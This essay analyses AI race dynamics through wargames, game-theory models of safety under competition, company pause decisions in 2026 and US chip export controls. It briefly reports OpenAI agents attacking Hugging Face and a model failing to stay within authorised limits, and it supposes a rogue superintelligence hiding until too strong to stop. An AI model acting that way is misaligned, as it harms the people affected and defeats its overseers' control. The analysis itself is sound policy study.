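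Finally, participants could ask for backup systems without finding the money, and for a channel to China without defending it in Congress. The notetakers were looking for capabilities worth building, so long wish lists were likely in any scenario. The exercises are better at exposing gaps, such as the missing shutdown plans, than at showing which gaps to fund first.

### The Canadian workshop

*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, considers several possible futures. It is based on a one-day workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held in Ottawa on 26 March 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives attended.

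The organisers built scenarios for 2030 by asking how fast AI advances, whether people can reliably control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. These questions have five, two and three possible answers, which gives 30 combinations, from which they chose five. In the five scenarios, AI stalls, AI advances but stops short of AGI, rival powers each control a superintelligence, a single power controls one, or a superintelligence exists that nobody controls. Unlike Sullivan and Feldman in their eight worlds, the organisers treated control as a separate question. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think it highly unlikely that people could control a superintelligence built by 2030, but they included scenarios in which people do because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

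They divide policies into "no regrets" actions and "necessary bets", which guard against the worst outcome in a particular scenario. The no-regrets list includes stronger cyberdefences, monitoring of AI incidents, emergency protocols, and stores of knowledge that would survive an internet shutdown. Participants in Robot Insurgency asked for similar things. The list also includes wide access to computing power and the adoption of reliable AI tools, provided unreliable ones stay out of critical systems. Removing regulatory barriers to adoption is instead a bet for the scenario where AI stalls. The bets for uncontrollable superintelligence include the ability to stop anyone in the world from building it until there is enough evidence that people can control it.

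Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to start on both lists now, because the cost is modest compared with the possible losses. But some of the bets conflict. The bet for a stall in AI progress calls for rapid adoption, while the bet for advanced AI that stops short of AGI calls for international limits on adoption if machines begin to replace people in making decisions. A government could combine them by speeding up adoption in offices and restricting it in nuclear command, but it would have to decide which other uses to restrict. The lists do not necessarily reflect the views of everyone at the workshop.

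Like Rendall and colleagues, they fear that people could not stop a rogue superintelligence. It might hide until it was too strong, so they consider prevention far safer. If they are right, most of what participants requested in Robot Insurgency would help only against weaker systems, or in the short period before a strong one spread.

### Race games from 2020 to 2024

An older game, Intelligence Rising, starts before anyone has lost control of AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of the game held between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose policies and divide their research effort between stronger AI and safety, and they can keep some of their moves secret. When a team builds the most advanced AI in the game, a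 dice roll determines whether it is safe.

Players usually addressed safety late. Companies told governments how important it was but often gave it low priority in their own research. Those racing to build the most advanced AI either ignored safety until the end or tried to get governments to pay for it. In quite a few games, the side that was falling behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Negotiations in the last turns usually failed, and some teams secretly broke the agreements they had signed. Good outcomes were most likely when players recognized the danger early, built trust over years, and made treaties with strong verification. Even then, the outcome usually still depended on chance.

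The attacks by losing teams are relevant to measures meant to secure an American lead, because a lead that frightens a rival may provoke the war it was meant to prevent. During these years, the facilitators became much more worried about a military conflict over AI and more willing to accept China "winning" the race, especially if an agreement guaranteed the autonomy of Western states.

But the game is weak evidence about how real companies behave. Three of its designers ran the sessions, decided many outcomes on the spot and later compiled the lessons from memory. They had kept written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players were interested in AI risk, and about half of the sessions took place in Britain. The designers also wrote the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so the racing was to be expected. The players did choose how much effort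 to put into safety and when, but they were trying to win a game, and the worst that could happen to them if they built an unsafe system was losing it.

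## How competition lowers the effort spent on safety

Unlike the players of Intelligence Rising, real developers would suffer in a disaster along with everyone else, so it is less obvious why they would accept a higher risk of one. The usual explanation is that a team can prefer taking that risk to losing the race. It may then cut precautions to stay ahead, and if its rivals do the same, all of them may end up in more danger than any wanted.

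Most arguments that a popular measure would do harm if misaligned AI is the main threat depend on the claim that competition lowers the effort spent on safety. This requires that precautions slow a team down and that the team cares who wins. The Manhattan Project shows how fear of a rival can weigh against caution. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) recounts that in 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations were flawed, but physicists still worried about a catastrophe until the first test in 1945. They continued partly because they feared a German bomb, although Germany had surrendered by the time of the test.

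### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes a simple model of this pressure, with the following rules.

- Each team has a capability *c*, meaning its skill at building AI.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds AI first. This is the same as ranking the teams by capability plus the risk they take, *c* + (1 − *s*).
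- The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The safety levels of the losers don't matter.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* measures enmity. At 0 the team does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, and call the gap between them the lead. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − lead. Its AI would then work with a probability of almost *s* − lead, which is also what overtaking is worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − *e* whenever the leader's AI works, so losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The laggard therefore gains by overtaking when

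*s* − lead > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > lead / *e*

The leader wants to win as safely as it can. It raises its safety to the point where the laggard no longer gains by overtaking, and stops there:

leader's safety = min(1, lead / *e*)

Armstrong and his co-authors reach the same result for any number of teams, with the lead measured between the top two.

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. The leader's safety is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. To overtake, the laggard would have to cut its safety to 0.2. Winning at that level is worth 0.2 to the laggard, and losing is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it has nothing to gain by overtaking. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the laggard could win with safety of almost 0.3, which is worth more than the 0.25 it would get by losing.

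In this model, a larger lead makes the world safer and more enmity makes it more dangerous. If the lead doubles to 0.4, or enmity halves to 0.25, the leader's safety level rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent. But a policy that raises the lead to 0.3 and enmity to 0.8 lowers safety slightly, to 0.375. The argument that a measure such as chip controls is good because it protects the American lead therefore also depends on how the measure affects enmity.

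### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows every team's capability. The table applies their formulas to a race where enmity is 0.5 and capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
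|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, because it tends to narrow the gap between the top two. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than corner-cutting. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Rendall and colleagues cite a survey that already found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries in 2020, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. They also warn that where developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one may determine the outcome.

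Less intuitively, teams are safest when nobody knows who is strong. Once they know, weak teams take more risks, and a leader with a close rival has to cut its precautions to stay in front. In 2013, Armstrong and his co-authors thought that real teams knew almost nothing about their own capability, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies can now compare their models on public tests, so today's race is probably closer to the bottom row.

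This finding is about capability and does not show that teams should hide how carefully they work. The paper notes that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

The model is deliberately crude. The teams choose once and learn nothing along the way, and disaster comes without warning. Precautions are also purely a disadvantage in the model, although in practice a system that reliably does what people ask may be easier to sell. The danger shrinks if the gains from cutting corners are small compared with differences in skill, so Armstrong and his co-authors suggest steering research towards approaches in which recklessness brings little advantage.

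### Capable laggards

In a preliminary draft, Stafford and colleagues study a race in which two states gradually learn more about a technology. In every period, each state either waits or uses what it has. A state that uses the technology can choose a powerful version that it understands poorly or a weaker, safer one. The state that is behind may catch up.

Here a larger lead does not always make the world safer. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is so far behind that it can hardly win even by cutting corners, the world is safer while the laggard stays behind. But if enmity is high and the laggard is quite capable, it may gamble on a risky version, which can push the leader into taking more risk too. Both sides would then be safer if the laggard caught up. Stafford and his co-authors compare this to a footrace. Runners who are neck and neck have little reason to cheat if they might be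 caught, and runners far behind give up. A runner slightly too far behind may see cheating as the only way to win.

In this model, keeping China slightly behind could be worse than either a huge American lead or a close race if China is capable and sees an American victory as a catastrophe. Enmity is the only factor that never reduces the risk, though it sometimes has no effect. Better safety research can increase the risk, because a state that believes a technology has become safer may use a more dangerous version of it. Past a certain level of safety, however, further improvements always reduce the total risk.

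### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

So far every team has raced. Whether states could agree not to race depends on what each would do if it trusted the other to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side wants to hold back if the other will, and races only if it expects the other to race.

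Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show that one simple game can take either form. Two countries choose between a careful pace and an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which stands for dangers such as loss of control, misuse and war. A careful country has a chance *x*, below one half, of beating an accelerating one. Accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

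(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

Mutual restraint is stable if *c* is above a threshold, which is 2 for the invented values *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25.

| What the countries do | Payoffs if *c* = 1 | Payoffs if *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay careful | 6 each | 6 each |
| One accelerates alone | 7 for it, 3 for the other | 5 for it, 1 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

In both columns, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too. This follows from the assumption that one country's haste is enough to create the full danger, so a second country's haste adds nothing to it. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result would change if two hurried programmes were more dangerous than one. In the example, if a second hurried programme added more than 2 to the cost, a country would do better to stay careful even against a racing rival.

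They also let the countries choose a pace over many rounds, with AGI arriving by chance in one of them. Restraint is easier to keep up when AGI is unlikely in any given round, because the ordinary profits from AI then matter more than the final prize. Suppose *c* = 1 and both countries keep to the pace they choose. If the chance of AGI in each round is 10 per cent, the careful pace has to bring in only about 0.11 more per round than racing alone would. At 50 per cent, it has to bring in 1 more. This suggests an agreement would be easier to reach before AGI looks imminent. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also concludes that accumulating risks such as misalignment and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation.

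In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race for superintelligence is a trust dilemma, and that the beliefs that make racing attractive also make it extremely dangerous. Advocates of racing believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care above all about survival. To be decisive, the advantage would have to arrive suddenly, or rivals would catch up or intervene. But a sudden leap would leave little time to work out how to control the system, and losing control of something that can defeat any army would be catastrophic. Rivals who saw the advantage coming would also have reason to attack first. Even if none did, the few people in charge of the system could overturn democracy at home.

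In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the other has more than a one-in-nine chance of doing so. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect.

Another example in the same paper supports the opposite conclusion. In it, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If a Chinese superintelligence is as bad as losing control, the United States should build. It should hold back only if it is more than 90 per cent confident that China will too. The two examples differ so much because being beaten is only slightly worse than a mutual race in the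 first, but a total loss in the second. Katzke and Futerman could reply that building also risks war and dictatorship, which would raise the 10 per cent figure.

A forum post from 2026 by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, puts the dividing line in terms of probability. Let *p* be the chance that the winner loses control, *W* the value of winning and *D* the cost of losing control. Building alone is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, so a state that trusts its rival should hold back if

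*p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

If *D* is nine times *W*, the line is at 10 per cent. The line does not depend on how bad it is to lose the race, but how sure a state must be that its rival will hold back does. If losing is as bad as winning is good, as the post assumes, a state that puts *p* at 20 per cent should hold back once it is about 44 per cent sure that its rival will. A state that puts *p* at just over 10 per cent has to be almost certain.

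According to the post, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the odds of AI takeover at 10 per cent or more. They may still want to continue. One reader replied that an individual might expect superintelligence to cure ageing and so value winning far more than a state would.

### A lead as time for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner shares this fear but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues in Situational Awareness that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it for safety. If it were two years ahead, it could pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move much of its computing power to alignment research. With a lead of only two months, it would have no margin to do either. He considers a treaty fanciful, because leaders who took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind could be permanent.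 Each would be tempted to break the treaty and would expect the other to do so.

The formula of Armstrong and his co-authors supports the first part of this argument, since a longer lead allows proportionally more safety if enmity stays the same. But an American lead over China would work this way only if several conditions hold.

How much a leading team can slow down for safety depends on its lead over the second-ranked team, which may be another American company. If two companies in California are two months apart, a two-year national lead over China gives neither of them time to slow down, unless the government or an agreement between the companies lets them use that time together. Less hostility between the companies would help, since each might find the other's success tolerable.

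A lead improves safety only if the leader also wants to use it for safety. In the model the leader always does, because it has no other use for a lead. A real government might use the time to increase its advantage instead. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has declared that it aims for "global AI dominance" while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

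Finally, China would have to let the United States finish. Katzke and Futerman argue that if Chinese spies can steal the research, the lead disappears, and if they can't, Beijing has more reason to use force. They also doubt that secrecy could hide a project that needed so much power, equipment and staff. Their argument weakens the case for counting on a lead, although it does not show that a tight race would be safer.

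Sarah Kreps makes a different case for speed in *Racing toward clarity*, her essay in a collection by Kreps and colleagues. She claims that accelerating AGI development could enhance strategic stability. The collection is about whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from a rapid race towards it. If the ambiguous period is the greater danger, that is a reason to get through it quickly. Rendall and colleagues write that this period could be dangerous because nobody can count AI systems as they count missiles, so two states might both believe that they would win a war. They also cite Kreps among writers who think AGI might reduce wars that begin with a misjudgement.

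This argument is serious if rivalry with China is the main threat. It is much weaker if the main threat is misaligned AI, because a shorter wait also leaves less time to learn how to control the systems. And if the ambiguity ended and two rivals turned out to be close together, the leader in Armstrong's model would cut its precautions.

### What companies did in 2026

Anthropic's conduct offers a partial test of the formula, in which a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the formula. It also supports Aschenbrenner, since a larger lead would leave Anthropic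 freer to stop.

OpenAI, by contrast, announced a two-week pause in part of its training in August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). In September it paused training of its latest models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI took these steps without any promise from its competitors to wait.

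A model of the race in which the only accident is the final disaster can't explain this well. OpenAI had just seen its systems do harm, and an AI system that exceeds its authority is a liability to the company that sells it. Abraham and colleagues noted in 2025 that haste might cause minor accidents, provoke a public backlash and so reduce the advantage of moving first. Visible accidents can therefore restore some caution even in a race. They would offer less protection against a system that behaved well until it was too strong to stop. Pausing for a few weeks is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the lead.

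Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, called for the industry to coordinate its pace and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed on its own only to a third proposal, to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, the news agency ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. The companies thus committed separately to the step that would slow them little and left the pacing itself to an agreement, as people in a trust dilemma would. Katzke and Futerman consider public promises a fairly weak way to bind anyone, because a player who breaks one loses mainly credibility.

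### Whether China is racing

The case for hurrying assumes that a rival is close behind and trying to win. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from policies that favour competition, and that neither the United States nor China yet has the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that China may be concentrating on spreading AI through its economy while American companies work on the most advanced systems.

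In Situational Awareness (2024), Aschenbrenner expected China to start racing once its leaders grasped what was at stake. He argued that it could then catch up by building power stations faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms. On his view, the lack of a visible race today is little evidence of what Beijing will do after the next breakthrough. China could also be racing in secret, as Sullivan and Feldman warn.

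Underestimating the American lead and overestimating it could both do harm. Suppose that enmity is 0.5 and the true American lead is 0.4, but Washington believes it is 0.2. The American project then runs with a safety level of 0.4 when it could have stayed ahead at 0.8, which triples the chance of disaster for no benefit. If the true lead is 0.2 and Washington believes it is 0.4, the project chooses 0.8, and a reckless rival can overtake it with a safety level of almost 0.6. The United States then loses the race, and the chance of disaster is still about 40 per cent. Believing that China is racing could also cause it to race, because Beijing may feel compelled to compete if it sees Washington preparing to win.

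## Export controls on chips

The United States limits chip sales to China to protect its lead in AI, but Beijing can read the limits as a sign of how far Washington will go to win. In the model from "Racing to the Precipice" (Armstrong et al.), the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between rivals, and the controls may raise both. If misaligned AI is the main danger, the value of the controls depends on whether they raise the lead or the enmity by a larger proportion, and on how long each increase lasts.

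### What the controls cover

An export control requires sellers to get a government licence before they send certain goods or know-how abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the U.S. Department of Commerce, writes the rules on chips. They apply at four points:

- finished processors above a set level of performance, such as Nvidia's, which developers use to train and run large models
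- high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to those processors quickly
- the tools that Chinese factories need to make advanced chips of their own, and the help that Americans may give those factories
- computing time, when a Chinese company rents restricted chips that stay in another country's data centre

Many chip-making tools come from foreign companies, such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. American officials claim authority over goods made abroad with American technology. According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, rules issued in December 2024 put a foreign tool under American control if it contains a single chip of American origin, and officials presume that every tool does.

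### From October 2022 to December 2026

The Biden administration first restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* describes this as the biggest shift in decades in US policy on technology exports to China. Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* reports that the rule also covered goods bound for Chinese supercomputers and barred Americans from supporting certain Chinese chip factories. A year later, officials tightened the limits to cover chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below them, and extended the controls to parts of the Middle East and to overseas companies headquartered in China. The December 2024 rules added high-bandwidth memory and more equipment.

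The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went furthest. It would have required licences worldwide, capped the computing power that most countries could buy, and controlled exports of some model weights. In May 2025, days before it was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

That appeared to leave Chinese companies free to rent the chips they could not buy. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that the October 2023 rule banned exports to other countries "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters, but did not specify whether that included renting out the chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips. The Bureau now claims that such rentals were always illegal.

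The administration then loosened the controls on finished chips. In December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping, Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is one generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips and two generations older than the Vera Rubin chips it now sells. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions officials set in January 2026. Officials would judge each application separately instead of refusing by default. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of what went to American customers, the chips had to pass independent tests, and the government would collect a 25 per cent tariff.

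Few chips reached China at first, although the US had approved many for sale. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported in July that a Commerce Department official had told Congress of only a "very small quantity". Between December 2025 and May 2026, the department approved 879,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that sellers had asked to ship, according to *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (Reuters, 2026). Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and then stopped shipping them. By that time, around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

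In November 2026 the administration tightened the controls again, amid a scandal over Nvidia's links to a company that investigators suspected of diverting chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November blocks much of the renting of chips by Chinese companies. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit equals the maximum power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and applies to groups of linked data centres as well as single ones.

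Sellers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets certain conditions. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. The same rule formally withdrew the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

Congress may soon go further. In early December, legislators agreed to put three bills into the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act would further restrict chip-making tools, first through talks with allies and then by applying American rules to their companies. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track chips or monitor inventories abroad. None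 was law at that point, but Congress has passed a defence package every year for half a century.

### Measuring the gap

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wants the government to enforce the controls more strictly. Its paper *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) predicts that the gap in AI capability between the United States and China should widen if technical trends hold and the controls increasingly hinder China. There is little sign of this yet. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released R1 a little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, and the two models performed about equally well. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the gap at four to seven months, but only for cyber tasks and two Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

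These two readings compare different models on different tests, so they do not establish a trend. They also do not show how far behind China would have been if its companies could have bought any chip. Without the controls, Chinese developers might have caught up.

A rough calculation suggests how much of a compute advantage a long lead would take. CNAS cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves every eight months, as methods improve. Suppose that Chinese developers get the same improvements as American ones at the same time, and have no other way to catch up. A developer with half the leader's compute would then match the leader's current model in 8 months, and one with a quarter would need 16. The delay in months is

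delay = 8 × log₂(leader's compute / laggard's compute)

By this formula, a gap of four to seven months means that the leader has only 1.4 to 1.8 times as much compute behind its best model. If the real compute advantage is larger, Chinese developers must be making up the difference by other means, such as distillation. CNAS reports a widespread belief that DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how, through distillation or talk at parties in Silicon Valley. The two-year lead that Aschenbrenner hoped for would require an eightfold compute advantage and no copying.

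Chatham House, a British think tank, doubts that chips can be a lasting chokepoint. Its *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites smuggling, DeepSeek's success with better memory management and synthetic data, and the growing importance of deploying AI, which does not always require the largest model or the newest chips. CNAS accepts that efficiency matters but replies that a country with more compute can still train the strongest systems, serve more users and run more of the experiments that lead to better methods. It adds that governments can control chips more easily than ideas because chips are physical goods with a narrow supply chain.

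Both can be right because they partly address different contests. Chatham House considers whether China can build good AI and put it to use, and it plainly can. CNAS focuses more on who reaches the most advanced capabilities first. If misaligned AI is the main danger, it also matters how soon a developer with poor precautions could build a system that people can't stop. Better methods bring that point closer for everyone. Chip controls can delay it for China but not for American developers.

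### Smuggling, renting and Chinese chips

The controls have had large gaps, so their record over the past four years is a poor guide to what strict enforcement would do. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer, including its co-founder, over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. If the allegations are true, the scheme moved technology worth slightly more than Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter before Nvidia stopped shipping there. Chatham House writes that smuggling is reportedly widespread and appears to be growing, though Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said for years that there was no evidence of it. Court cases can establish a minimum size for the trade but not a total, because undetected shipments are never prosecuted.

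Renting chips may have mattered as much, because the companies involved had little reason to hide it. The November rule will make renting harder, but a Chinese firm could still rent amounts below the limit from many unconnected data centres. The Vanguard USA reports that the rule also requires data centres and chip exporters to check who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. Its effect will depend partly on how thorough those checks are.

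The controls may also push China to make its own chips. Trump gave this as a drawback of a complete ban, telling reporters in November that China would make them anyway, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). China's state chip fund has put close to $100 billion into domestic production, by CNAS's count, and CNAS researchers warn that this could eventually lead to a supply chain beyond American control. In 2023, Huawei surprised American officials with a phone that the controls should have prevented, which Chatham House considers an early example of this response.

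The chips held in Hong Kong are better evidence of what Beijing wants. It has limited imports of the H200 to encourage Chinese companies to use domestic processors, even though Washington had approved the sales. A supporter of the controls can say that China was always going to seek independence, so the controls did little harm. A critic can answer that Beijing learned from four years of controls not to depend on American suppliers, and that a brief relaxation could not change that. The evidence fits both accounts, but it weakens the argument, which Nvidia has long favored, that selling older chips would keep Chinese developers attached to American technology.

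It is hard to tell how many good AI chips Chinese factories make from the money China has spent or the chips it has turned away. The controls on equipment probably matter most here, because without the best tools Chinese factories will find it harder to replace Nvidia's products. Eastland reports that ASML expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from China, so Chinese factories are still buying many tools. If China made its own chips, it would be much harder to slow down, and its chips would fall outside any system that tracked American ones.

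### Fewer developers, or faster American ones

Supporters who worry about misalignment hope that controls will reduce the number of competitors, since a race with fewer teams is usually safer in Armstrong et al.'s model. Chinese developers short of chips might give up on the most advanced systems and concentrate on applications. But several American companies would still be racing one another, and they are generally the ones closest to building a dangerous system.

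The Diffusion Rule suited this aim better than its replacement in one respect, because it would have controlled model weights, making it harder for new developers to get a frontier system without training one.

Controls on chips could even speed up American companies. If American developers want more chips than manufacturers can supply, each chip that cannot go to China is available to them. The US government has written this preference for American buyers into policy. Under the January 2026 conditions, sales of the H200 to China could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers. An earlier bill, the Gain AI Act, would have given American companies priority in buying AI chips. This is a clear advantage if rivalry with China is the main threat. If misalignment is the main threat, the controls still slow China and widen the American lead, but they may also speed up the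 leading companies and leave less time to solve alignment.

A longer lead would help if the leader used it to develop AI more carefully, but supporters of the controls seldom ask for that. CNAS's main recommendations cover enforcement, foreign partnerships and investment. The closest they come to addressing misalignment is a call for better security and risk management in data centres. Few of the American chip rules apply to American AI laboratories. Companies might use the extra months for safety, but the controls do not require it.

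### When the lead grows and so does the enmity

The race formula can be used to compare these effects. With a starting lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4.

| Situation | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Lead doubles, enmity stays the same | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Lead and enmity both double | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
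| Lead shrinks back, enmity stays high | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

In this model, export controls make the world safer only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. If they double both, they harm diplomacy and trade without making the world safer.

The last row is the most worrying. Smuggling, better methods and Chinese factories could erode the US lead, while Beijing may remember the hostility for much longer. The world would then be more dangerous than if the controls had never existed. Frequent policy changes carry a similar risk. Chatham House complains that Trump relaxed controls on some chips while Congress pushed to tighten them, which left allies unable to plan. Beijing could likewise conclude that the United States intended to hold it back, even if the controls did little to slow it.

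China's enmity matters more here than America's, because fear of losing tempts the side that is behind to take risks. Enmity cannot exceed 1 in the model, so the controls can do less damage if China is already very hostile. If China regards an American victory as almost the worst possible outcome, with enmity at, say, 0.8, the controls can raise it by at most a quarter, and they would be worthwhile if they lengthened the lead by more than a quarter. The same policy could do much more harm if China is only mildly hostile, because its enmity has more room to rise.

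The formula may still make the controls look better than they are. If Stafford and colleagues are right about capable laggards, the worst controls would be strong enough to keep China behind but too weak to take it out of the race.

### Whether the controls provoke racing

The idea of controlling compute began among people who worried about AI in general, according to the technology analyst Paul Triolo in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. He writes that researchers interested in alignment popularised compute as a chokepoint, and that around 2021 and 2022 the concern about misuse by anyone narrowed to a concern about China. Officials then combined the idea with the belief that whoever reached AGI first would gain a decisive advantage.

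Triolo thinks the belief that the first country to build AGI will win permanently is dangerous, whether or not it is true. It gives each government a strong reason to stop the other from getting there first, and each might consider attacking the data centres where the other trains its strongest models. The danger is greater because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures the most advanced American chips. If Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan when it otherwise would not.

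Some people who fear misaligned AI say that the export controls were a declaration of hostility that started the race. They also argue that separating the US and Chinese economies gives each country less to lose from racing, and that nobody could justify the controls without believing that a race was coming anyway.

The claim that chip controls start a race to superintelligence is hard to reconcile with China's actions. If Rendall and colleagues are right that Beijing shows no public sign of racing, four years of controls have not yet started one. Beijing has mostly retaliated through trade. Its earlier response to the controls included bans on exports of critical minerals, and it threatened countermeasures against the November rule, as NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported. Analysts told CNA for *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Beijing was ready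 to respond in kind to further American restrictions. That is hostile, but a government can restrict mineral exports without speeding up its AI laboratories.

The controls may have done more to encourage racing in Washington, by making it normal to treat Chinese progress in AI as an American loss. Triolo points to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who warned in 2017 that a race between the two countries could lead to safety catastrophes and by 2024 wanted limits on China's access to chips and equipment. Amodei might answer that he supports controls because he expects a race and wants the more careful side to win.

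Critics also say the controls keep safety researchers apart. Triolo argues that American policy has blocked an international system for AI safety, because no rules can work worldwide without the Chinese government and Chinese companies. But he also reports that some contact continued. In February 2025, more than two years after the first controls, he attended a closed meeting at the Paris AI summit where China presented its new AI safety institute.

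The two governments can also talk while tightening controls. On 20 November 2026, the day after the new rule took effect, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU noted that he did not say what they would contain or how they would apply. China's account of the summit also mentioned more cooperation on AI. This counts against the view that controls make cooperation impossible, though a vague promise between two leaders is much weaker cooperation than researchers sharing results. The promise may also depend on Trump. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis quoted by NDTV, calls him Xi's "best option" at a time when China needs to stop further controls.

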